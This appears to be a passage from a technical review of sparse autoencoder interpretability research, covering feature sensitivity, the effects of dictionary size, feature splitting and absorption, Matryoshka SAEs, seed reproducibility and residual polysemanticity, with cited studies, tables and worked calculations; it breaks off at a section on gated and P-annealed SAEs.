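Interpretability tests mostly check whether the inputs that activate a feature have something in common. They are much worse at showing whether the feature also fires on other inputs of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call this sensitivity and measure it without writing a description of the feature.

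For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 short snippets of activating text, including the 10 strongest examples, and wrote 10 new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires. For instance, if the snippets all mention watermelons, the new texts should too, and a watermelon feature should fire on all of them.

Across 29 JumpReLU SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 between 20 and 200, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Most features in the larger dictionaries still fire on most of the new texts, but the proportion of misses is roughly double, at about 14% compared with about 7%.

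Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in the SAEBench dictionaries, which are much smaller. Tian and colleagues chose SAEs with an L0 as close as possible to 80 at each size, and found the decline in all seven SAE types in both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. These included Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to help with the problems of large dictionaries. For the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, the decline remained after they controlled for how often the features fire.

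GPT-4.1-mini might write worse imitations for narrow features, which would lower their measured sensitivity. To check this, human raters compared real activating examples with 62 imitations that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% for real activating texts. Even if the other 21% were all bad imitations, and the proportion were the same at both sizes, they would explain only about 1.5 of the 7 percentage points by which sensitivity fell. The raters saw only features with high interpretability scores, so this check provides little evidence about features that are harder to describe.

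A feature can have low sensitivity without being polysemantic. For example, a feature that fires on half of all mentions of watermelons, and on nothing else, has one meaning and could have a perfect interpretability score. But its description would mislead anyone who used the feature to find mentions of watermelons, because they would miss half of them.

The two measures are only weakly related. In a dictionary of a million features with an L0 of 107, their correlation was 0.24. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

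### What share passes at a million features?

These numbers also give a rare example of an interpretable share in a very large dictionary, with an expansion factor of 455×. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 random features and kept 2,061 for testing. If all 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 came from that group, they make up 65% of it. With SAEBench's 14 passages, a score of at least 0.9 means the judge made at most one mistake per feature.

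Tian and colleagues left out 7,939 features that either fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens or often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. These exclusions matter more than the exact percentage, because the interpretable share of the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 13%, if every excluded feature would have failed the interpretability test, to 93%, if all would have passed.

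The share of features excluded from testing also grows with dictionary size. It averaged 35% for SAEBench dictionaries and ranged from 51% for *Gemma Scope* dictionaries of 65,000 features to 79% for those of a million. That leaves about 32,000 testable features in the smaller *Gemma Scope* dictionaries and about 220,000 in the larger ones, a sevenfold increase for a 16-fold larger dictionary.

Many of the excluded features may be good. A feature for a rare disease would fail the frequency filter, and one that depends on a paragraph of context would fail the other filter. But the comparison of sensitivity across sizes covers about half of the features in the smaller dictionaries and a fifth of those in the larger ones, and these are probably the simpler features.

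### Finding and removing known concepts

Researchers can also choose a concept in advance and look for a feature that matches it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses three sets of nested categories, including one based on the first letters of words and another on cities. It scores each category by F1, which is high only if a feature fires on most of the right inputs and few of the wrong ones. The average F1 generally improved with dictionary size and was highest at 65,000 or 131,000 features.

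Individual concepts don't always follow the average. The F1 for words beginning with "a" fell as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. A researcher comparing only two sizes could have found an improvement, a decline or no change, depending on the pair.

This test doesn't measure the interpretable share. A dictionary needs only a few good features to do well on a concept, so the average F1 could keep rising even if most of the added features were worthless. A larger dictionary also offers more candidates to choose from, but the scores come from test data, which should prevent a feature from scoring well by luck alone.

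For most types of SAE tested in SAEBench, larger dictionaries worked less well for removing a concept by switching off a limited number of features. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to use gender as well as profession. They then set a fixed number of gender-related features, usually 20, to zero and checked how well the classifier identified professions when gender no longer predicted them.

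The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues changed the number of features they removed, which suggests that it did not occur only because twenty features are a smaller part of a larger dictionary. They suspect that the larger dictionaries spread a concept over more features. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception and generally improved with size.

The effect of dictionary size also depends on the layer. In an earlier set of SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a few features could detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Larger dictionaries were strictly worse at this in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the results in later layers were mixed. Most of the comparisons in this section use one middle layer of one model, so their results may not hold for other layers.

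### Could sparsity explain the trend?

When researchers change the dictionary size, they can hold either the L1 penalty or L0 fixed, and the choice can affect the result. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often improves the automated interpretability score, but Tian and colleagues found that features were more sensitive in SAEs with a higher L0. If L0 changes along with dictionary size, part of any trend may come from L0.

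A fixed L1 penalty doesn't keep L0 fixed. A larger dictionary may have a single feature that fits an input for which a smaller one needs two, which lowers L0. It may also cover concepts that the smaller one left out, which raises L0. Cunningham and colleagues' scores could therefore have stayed level because two effects cancelled out. Templeton and colleagues also used the same L1 penalty for all three of their dictionaries, and report only that L0 was below 300 in each.

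Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by holding L0 close to 50. L0 rose slightly, from 49.4 to 50.7, so a falling L0 can't explain their rising scores. The fixed L0 may be too low for the larger dictionaries, but that would lower their scores, so it can't explain the increase either.

The best approach is to train SAEs with several values of L0 at each size and compare the whole curves. Karvonen and colleagues partly do this by averaging over a range of L0. They warn that the L0 values within the range differ between types of SAE, and recommend using the averages to look at trends with size rather than to rank the types.

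### Could training explain it?

Larger dictionaries often get less training per feature. The average number of times a feature fires during training is the number of tokens times L0, divided by the dictionary size. Luo and colleagues used 100 million activation vectors and an L0 of 50, so the average feature fired 2.4 million times in the dictionary of 2,048 features and 305,000 times in the dictionary of 16,384. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, which at an L0 of 80 gives 9.8 million firings per feature in the smallest dictionaries and 610,000 in the largest.

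More training generally makes features easier to interpret. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the average automated score kept rising throughout training, though on many of their measures most of the improvement came in the first tenth. Bricken and colleagues also found that more data made features subjectively sharper.

The larger dictionaries are at a disadvantage when the amount of data is held fixed. Their scores rose anyway, so a fairer comparison would probably show a bigger rise. The same disadvantage weakens Cunningham and colleagues' finding that scores stay level. They note that larger dictionaries take longer to converge, but they gave every dictionary in this comparison the same 20 million vectors.

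Unequal training is more of a problem for the unfavorable results on large dictionaries. Undertrained encoders might miss some of the inputs that a feature should fire on, which would look like a loss of sensitivity caused by size. Nobody has ruled out this explanation, at least for the SAEBench dictionaries.

### Are rare features just easier to test?

Features in a larger dictionary fire less often on average. L0 is the sum of all the features' firing rates, so the average rate is L0 divided by the dictionary size. In Luo and colleagues' SAEs, the average feature fires on 2.4% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and 0.3% in the largest.

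Rare features tend to be narrow, and narrow features are easier to score well on when the non-activating passages are random. Suppose a feature is described as "sport", and 5% of ordinary passages fit this description although the feature doesn't fire on them. If each test uses ten random passages, there is on average one such near miss in every two tests. For a feature described as "tennis serves", the figure might be 0.1% of passages, or one near miss in every hundred tests.

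If the judge wrongly says yes to every near miss, the sport feature loses about half a passage out of 14, and its score drops by 0.035 compared with the tennis feature's. The entire rise in Luo and colleagues' table is 0.048. The percentages in the example are invented but not extreme, so easy negative examples could account for most of the rise.

The sport feature should score somewhat lower, since its description predicts firings that don't happen. But the tennis feature may have the same fault. It could fail to fire on half of all passages about tennis serves, and random passages would almost never reveal this. Tian and colleagues' test would, because it uses new text that closely resembles the activating examples. This difference between the tests probably helps explain why larger dictionaries look better on random negatives and worse on the harder test.

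There is a little direct evidence that features that are usually off and occasionally very active get higher scores. Cunningham and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between a feature's simulation score and the skew of its activations, which is high for such features. The correlation is weak and pools dictionaries of all sizes, so it doesn't show how much of a difference between sizes skew could explain.

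Testing only on random passages doesn't solve the problem, because rare features hardly ever fire in them. Cunningham and colleagues tried this with 640 tokens per feature and got much lower scores, although the learned features still beat the baselines.

A fairer test would choose non-activating passages that are similar to the activating ones. The researchers could use passages that activate a neighbouring feature, so that scoring a tennis feature requires telling tennis from badminton, and scoring a sport feature requires telling sport from dance. If the average score still rose with dictionary size, the result would be much more convincing.

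### Which trends hold up?

| Measure | Change as the dictionary grows | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average automated score | Level or slightly up | Cunningham and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues, Luo and colleagues | Random negatives are easier for rare features |
| Interpretable share of live features | Probably level or slightly up | Inferred from the average scores | An average can rise while the share falls |
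| Interpretable share of the whole dictionary | Down when dead features accumulate | Templeton and colleagues | Better training can keep features alive |
| Number of interpretable features | Up | Follows from roughly level scores and more live features | Variants of one concept count separately |
| Sensitivity | Down | Tian and colleagues | The test leaves out most features in the largest dictionaries |
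| Best match for a known concept | Up on average | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | It ignores the rest of the dictionary |
| Removing a concept with a few features | Worse for most types of SAE | Karvonen and colleagues | Few labelled concepts |

The growth in the number of interpretable features is the best supported of these trends. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest dictionary had 11 times as many live features as the smallest. The number of interpretable features would have shrunk only if the interpretable share of live features had fallen by more than 90%, and no average score in these studies fell by nearly that much.

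The rise in the share of live features is much less certain. Both the theory of hedging and the SAEBench scores suggest it, at least up to about 65,000 features in Gemma-2-2B. But the increase is small enough that harder negative examples might remove it, and the Pythia-70M scores were flat even without them. These results don't support a rule such as "the share rises by five points with each doubling", and a figure measured at 8× shouldn't be used to estimate the figure at 64×, or vice versa.

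## What do the extra features in a larger dictionary represent?

The extra features in a larger dictionary represent a mix of new concepts, narrower versions of old ones, and combinations of several concepts. In GPT-2 small, about 43% of the features in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. All three kinds of feature can pass an interpretability test, so the interpretable share can stay high even if the number of distinct concepts grows more slowly than the dictionary. As more specific features appear, some general features also fail to activate on some relevant inputs. Retraining the same SAE from different random weights gives a partly different set of features.

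### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature from a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 text in a smaller dictionary and three in a larger one, which fired on letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a second example from the same work, in which a feature for mathematical text splits into features for particular kinds of mathematics.

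Splitting lowers the training loss even if every token still activates just one of these features. Suppose the three kinds of base64 have unit-length directions with pairwise inner products of 0.5. The best single feature points along their average and has an inner product of 0.82 with each. It leaves a squared error of 0.33 on every base64 token of strength 1, whereas three separate features leave none.

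In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found a similar split in GPT-2 small. Their 768-feature dictionary has one feature for weekdays, while their 49,152-feature dictionary has separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, plus some that cover more than one day. The direction of the single weekday feature is close to the average of the larger dictionary's weekday features, as in the base64 calculation.

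### Sorting new features from variants

To find out how much of a larger dictionary is new, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features (expansion factors of 1× and 2×) from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they found the feature in the smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. If the cosine similarity was at most 0.7, they called the larger dictionary's feature novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction feature, meaning a variant of a feature already in the smaller dictionary.

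They checked this sorting by stitching, which means copying a feature from the larger SAE into the smaller one. A feature with new information should lower the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, while a variant should raise it because the SAE then adds the same information to its reconstruction twice.

| Group | Lowers the error | Raises the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel features | 628 | 29 | 657 |
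| Variants | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The novel features make up 43% of the larger dictionary, and nearly all of them helped. The post's summary gives about 35%, which doesn't match these counts. One novel feature fires on "make sure". The three closest features in the smaller dictionary concern words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect", with similarities of only 0.30 to 0.35, so none of them could replace it.

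Adding all 657 novel features lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The error of the full 1,536-feature dictionary is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so the novel features account for about half of the improvement. Replacing old features with groups of their variants mostly made the representation sparser.

The two groups aren't clean, though. About a third of the variants also lowered the error, so they carried some new information. The cutoff also treats splits inconsistently. If an old feature splits into n new ones, each pair of which has a cosine similarity of c, and the old feature points along their average, then its similarity to each new one is

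$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

With c = 0.3, this is 0.81 for a split into two and 0.63 for a split into seven. The two-way split would produce variants, while the seven-way split would produce "novel" features, even though the concept is not new. Some of the 43% could be finely split features of this kind.

Those dictionaries are also very small, but another experiment in the same post suggests a similar figure for larger ones. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768 features and worked through successively larger dictionaries, adding each feature whose similarity to every feature already collected was below 0.7. After the last dictionary, which has 49,152 features, they had collected about 40,000. The seven dictionaries contain 97,536 features in total, so about 41% of the candidates after the first 768 were novel.

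There is less evidence from other models. For Pythia-410M, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries of 8,192 and 16,384 features and reported similar results, but gave no counts. Leask and colleagues also stitched two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, of 16,384 and 32,768 features, with a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.7. They picked both cutoffs after exploring the data, so a percentage for Gemma wouldn't be directly comparable with the 43% for GPT-2.

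Leask and colleagues noticed that some features in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one. The incentive to merge concepts that occur together explains this, while splitting doesn't. In their illustration, a larger dictionary replaces separate features for colours and shapes with combinations such as "blue square". With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 features would become 100. All 100 would be easy to describe, but they would add no information.

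### Taking learned features apart

If learned features are combinations, it should be possible to split them into their parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 units, called meta-latents, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four meta-latents.

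The meta-latents in a feature that fires on Albert Einstein include ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The Android feature breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

On average, the meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the meta-SAE has found real structure. But the 45% it leaves out is a lot, and may be what distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, since "famous", "German" and "scientist" fit both.

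To test whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-latents and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random features. For example, descriptions that mention science and Germany are enough to pick a feature for Einstein over one for rugby.

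The meta-latents pointed in similar directions to the features of an ordinary SAE with a similarly small dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Features in a large dictionary therefore seem to be built partly from the features in a small one.

A feature for Einstein is still monosemantic by any ordinary test. The meta-SAE shows that it isn't atomic, because it can be divided into smaller meaningful parts. This doesn't tell us whether GPT-2 itself represents Einstein as a combination of those parts or with a separate direction. If GPT-2 had a separate direction for Einstein that lay close to its directions for Germany and science, the meta-SAE would produce much the same decomposition.

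### How a general feature stops firing

In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires on them instead. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which doesn't fire on "short" because another feature represents that word.

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as a direction s and the rest of what it knows about "short" as a direction t. Both have length one and they are perpendicular. The activation vector for "short" is then s + t, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

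| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" feature | t | s + t, rescaled to length one |
| Active on "short" | "starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm | 2 | 1.41 |
| Number of active features | 2 | 1 |

Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and it favours the second. The encoder can easily produce the second solution if the "starts with S" feature computes s − t, which is 1 on another word with S, such as "sun", and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

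A combination such as "blue square" takes up an extra place in the dictionary, but absorption doesn't. The word "short" always starts with S, so its feature can include the S direction. The same incentive exists whenever one concept implies another, as "India" implies "Asia" and "pig" implies "mammal".

First letters are convenient for measuring absorption because the correct answers are known. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier that identifies first letters from only k learned features. If allowing one more feature clearly improves the classifier, the paper counts that letter as split across several features. In one *Gemma Scope* SAE, this happened for L but not for N.

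SAEBench then counts a case of absorption when two conditions hold. The main features for the letter must miss a word that an ordinary classifier trained on the full activations gets right, and a different learned feature must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the letter's direction. The second condition separates absorption from cases where a feature simply fails to fire.

### Absorption, dictionary size and training

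Feature absorption is more common in larger dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* reports higher absorption rates in wider and sparser *Gemma Scope* SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features in every type of SAE they tested except the Matryoshka SAE.

A larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of a general one. Suppose a general feature detects words that start with S, and there are 1,000 such words, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. If every word with its own feature were absorbed, the general feature would miss 39% of occurrences when the ten most common words had their own features, and 69% when the top 100 did.

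Measured rates can be much lower. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 12% for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 87 on Qwen3-8B, after training on 500 million tokens.

More training doesn't seem to reduce absorption. The absorption rate for the same kind of SAE rose from 2.6% with 5 million training tokens to 4.9% with 25 million and 5.6% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the rate was on average 9.8 percentage points higher with 500 million tokens than with 5 million. The rise isn't steady in every configuration, and for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma the difference could be due to chance. This pattern fits the explanation above, because if absorption lowers the loss, better optimisation won't remove it. It also means that researchers who train every dictionary on the same data may underestimate how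 much the largest ones would absorb with enough training.

Absorption barely lowers interpretability scores. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the S feature fires on 95% of words that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. With the description "words that start with S" and a flawless judge, its balanced accuracy would be 0.975. The "short" feature would also score well, although its direction now contains a second concept. Absorption probably explains some of the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in larger dictionaries, since it makes features miss inputs that fit their descriptions.

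### What Matryoshka SAEs prevent and what they cost

A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption by training parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Ghosh and colleagues divide their dictionary into groups of 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 17/32 of the features. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, this means reconstructing the activation from the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them.

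Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is in the last group. If the S feature fires on "short", the first group's reconstruction lacks only t and has a squared error of 1. If the S feature doesn't fire, the reconstruction lacks both s and t, and the error is 2. Absorption still saves one active feature in the full dictionary, but it now adds 1 to the squared error in each of the four smaller ones. It adds no error if both features are in the same group, so the design can reduce absorption without eliminating it.

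Ghosh and colleagues measured how much it helps on Qwen3-8B, using four SAEs that each have 65,536 features and were trained on 500 million tokens.

| SAE | L0 | Absorption | Average automated score | Model performance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 87 | 12.0% | 0.866 | 98.9% |
| Matryoshka | 86 | 2.6% | 0.850 | 98.4% |
| BatchTopK | 174 | 12.9% | 0.838 | 99.1% |
| Matryoshka | 171 | 2.1% | 0.822 | 98.9% |

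The last column compares the SAE's reconstruction with zeroed activations, so small differences near 100% can matter more than they seem to. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less well at a given sparsity. The benefits were clearest at 65,000 features and may be small or absent in smaller dictionaries. Another drawback is the stronger hedging in the inner groups.

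The Matryoshka SAEs' automated interpretability scores are 0.016 lower in both comparisons, so a researcher who chose by score alone would pick the SAE with five or six times as much absorption.

### Which concepts get a feature?

Templeton and colleagues report that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to contain a feature for it. For instance, a larger dictionary had features for certain chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

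Michaud and colleagues' simplest model predicts this. If the second most common concept is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on, then a dictionary with twice as many useful features can represent concepts that are half as common.

The nominal dictionary size overstates this reach because some features are dead. Even if each live feature covered a different concept, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would reach concepts only about 11 times as rare as those the smallest reaches, not 32 times. If only 41% of the added live features were novel, as in GPT-2, the figure would be about five times. These are rough estimates, since nobody knows whether GPT-2's percentage applies to a much larger model.

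Frequency here means how often a concept appears in the SAE's training text. A concept that rarely appears there may have no feature even if the language model represents it well, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If an SAE discovers features that exist in the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same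 partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

SAEs with 32,768 features trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,072 features, the share was 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865 on a balanced test, even though the feature paired with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. However, features shared by more SAEs scored higher on average.

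Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less in Pythia-160M. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform pattern in a bigger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained many TopK SAEs for each setting and compared only the decoder directions, again with a cutoff of 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

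| Model and layer | Stable at 16,384 | Stable at 32,768 | Stable at 65,536 | Unstable at 16,384 | Unstable at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% | 14% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% | 6% | 47% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% | 6% | 11% |
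| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% | 0.5% | 2% |

Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the stable share fell in six of the nine settings, rose in two and barely changed in one. The decline is most consistent in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models. Even there, the number of stable features rises. In layer 18, it grows from about 11,000 to 33,000, so 45% of the added features are stable, compared with 68% of the features in the smallest dictionary. In layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share's jump to 47% could come from dead features, because a feature that never trains keeps its random starting direction.

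The type of SAE matters at least as much as size. In GPT-2's layer 7, a ReLU SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 62 had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, while a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64 had 52% stable and 10% unstable. However, the ReLU SAE's reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

These results also provide a baseline that stitching lacked. In the main TopK setting, a feature had a counterpart in another run about 75% of the time on average, so under the stitching cutoff, about a quarter of a dictionary would look novel compared with another of the same size. This effect should be smaller in the ReLU SAEs that Bussmann and Leask used, but comparing two equally large dictionaries would show how much of their 43% comes from size.

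### More data and shared subspaces

SAEs trained on more data share more features, but not all of them. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million-token SAE's long before that, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's features have stopped changing.

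Only the amount of data changes within each comparison, so this doesn't test the effect of random seeds or dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues compared seeds at training lengths of up to 10 billion tokens. The unstable fraction fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

The features that remain unstable change direction from run to run but lie in roughly the same part of activation space, so they aren't random noise. For example, any two perpendicular directions in a plane can describe every point on it, which means two SAEs can cover the same plane with different features.

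Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 underlying features ordinary directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the other 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

Unstable features also matter less to the model. In GPT-2, removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or next-token predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely they fire. The descriptions of unstable features tend to be about spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

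### Has the SAE found the network's own features?

A high interpretable share doesn't show that an SAE has found the full list of features. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds shared 42% of their features. Suppose 80% of the features in each pass some test of interpretability. Even if every shared feature passes, another 38% of each dictionary would be interpretable but missing from the other, so nearly half of the interpretable features in each SAE would depend on the seed. Together, the two SAEs would have more distinct interpretable features than either dictionary can hold, so neither could be the full list.

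Some of the unshared features may still be real. If the network has far more underlying features than the dictionary can hold, two runs could each learn a different selection of the rarer ones. But the unshared features could also be two ways of dividing the same plane, and an interpretability score isn't enough to determine which is the case.

Reproducibility is better evidence than a good description that a feature reflects something the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, but features could still get high automated interpretability scores.

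Stability across runs isn't proof either. If merging "blue" and "square" or leaving "short" out of the S feature lowers the loss, many runs with the same loss may do it, and the resulting features will look stable. Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. That is sensible advice for detecting or changing a known concept. To support a claim about what the network itself computes, researchers also need to change a feature's activation and check that the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts, as Templeton and colleagues did with the feature for errors in code.

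## How much polysemanticity remains in features that pass the tests?

Some polysemanticity remains in learned features that pass the usual tests, but nobody has measured how much. Many tests barely sample a feature's weak activations, so they can miss additional meanings there. An SAE's most-used features also score slightly worse than the rest on one new test, though that test doesn't count meanings directly. Every SAE also fails to reconstruct part of the network's activity, and the percentage of features that are interpretable doesn't describe that part.

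### Weak activations

Of all the firings of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, 81% are on Arabic script. The share is 98% for firings above a strength of 5 and 25% for the weakest. If a judge sees 20 random firings from above 5, there is a 94% chance that at most one isn't on Arabic script. Among 20 of the weakest firings, about 15 wouldn't be. The feature therefore easily passes a test on strong activations but would probably fail one on weak activations.

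When a feature fires on text that doesn't fit its interpretation, it doesn't necessarily have a second meaning. In the hand-worked reconstruction at the start of this report, the citations feature fired on Korean text only because the two directions overlapped. Some misfits may also be errors in the formula used to identify matches. For a similar feature that fires on DNA sequences, all ten random examples above a strength of 6 were DNA. The formula rejected many of the weaker examples, but some of those rejections were wrong because it misses DNA that contains spaces, punctuation or missing bases.

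Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, and found an Arabic feature in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first Arabic feature. The second feature was more specific to Arabic when it activated weakly. This suggests that at least some of the first feature's weak activations on other text are due to chance in training.

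"Towards Monosemanticity" argues that strong activations matter most. In a one-layer transformer, a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, so a firing at 0.5 has about a tenth of the effect of a firing at 5. When the paper weights the Arabic feature's firings by strength, most of the total comes from Arabic text. For example, if the 19% of firings on other text had an average strength of 0.5 and the Arabic ones an average of 5, the other text would account for only 2.3% of the feature's total activation.

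This is a good argument for one feature in a one-layer model. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues say they have no conclusive version of it, since later layers can respond nonlinearly. Weak activations can also add up on a single token. If 10 features fire at a strength of 5 and 40 fire at 0.5, the weak ones make up 29% of the total activation, even if each is negligible for its own feature.

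Researchers could settle much of this by zeroing an SAE's weakest activations at several cutoffs, as Tigges and colleagues did with weak neuron activations. This would show how high the cutoff can go before the model's predictions get worse. Researchers could then judge each feature only on its activations above that cutoff.

### Are the most-used features less interpretable?

An interpretable share that counts all features equally could hide problems in the features that an SAE uses most, so Zhang and Wang tested those features separately. They call a feature's share of the total activation its dominance. For feature i on input x, it is

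$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input. If three features are active at strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Mean dominance over inputs varies widely between features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often together supply an average of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, each of the ten would on average supply almost 130 times the average feature's share.

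They evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven types, mostly on models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. For each SAE, they sorted the features by mean dominance, divided them into quarters and sampled 20 from each quarter. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, described each feature from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. It then used the description to rank three other passages by activation: one from near the top of the feature's range, one somewhat lower and one from the bottom. Only the exact order counts as correct, so random guessing succeeds about 17% of the time.

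The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. The difference is statistically clear (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸) but small, about half a question out of the 20 asked per feature. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of SAEs, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. If the dominant quarter carried 80% of all activation, weighting features by activation would lower the overall average only from 63.5% to 62.3%.

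It is less clear that the gap measures polysemanticity. A feature with one meaning that is simply on or off would score 50%, because the judge can spot the passage where it is off but has to guess the order of the other two. A feature that fires strongly on French and more weakly on dogs, with the description "French text", would also score 50%, because the judge can put the French passage first but has to guess the order of the dog passage and the one where the feature is off. A feature can therefore lose points because it has a second meaning or because its strength is hard to predict from a short description.

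The test also covers only common features. With Zhang and Wang's typical settings, a feature had to fire in at least 5% of the passages (80 of 1,600), each 16 tokens long. A feature for Arabic script would probably not have qualified.

### Where the gap disappears

The gap depends on the type of SAE. The table includes gated SAEs, which use separate calculations to choose the active features and to set their strengths, and P-annealed SAEs, which gradually change their sparsity penalty during training.

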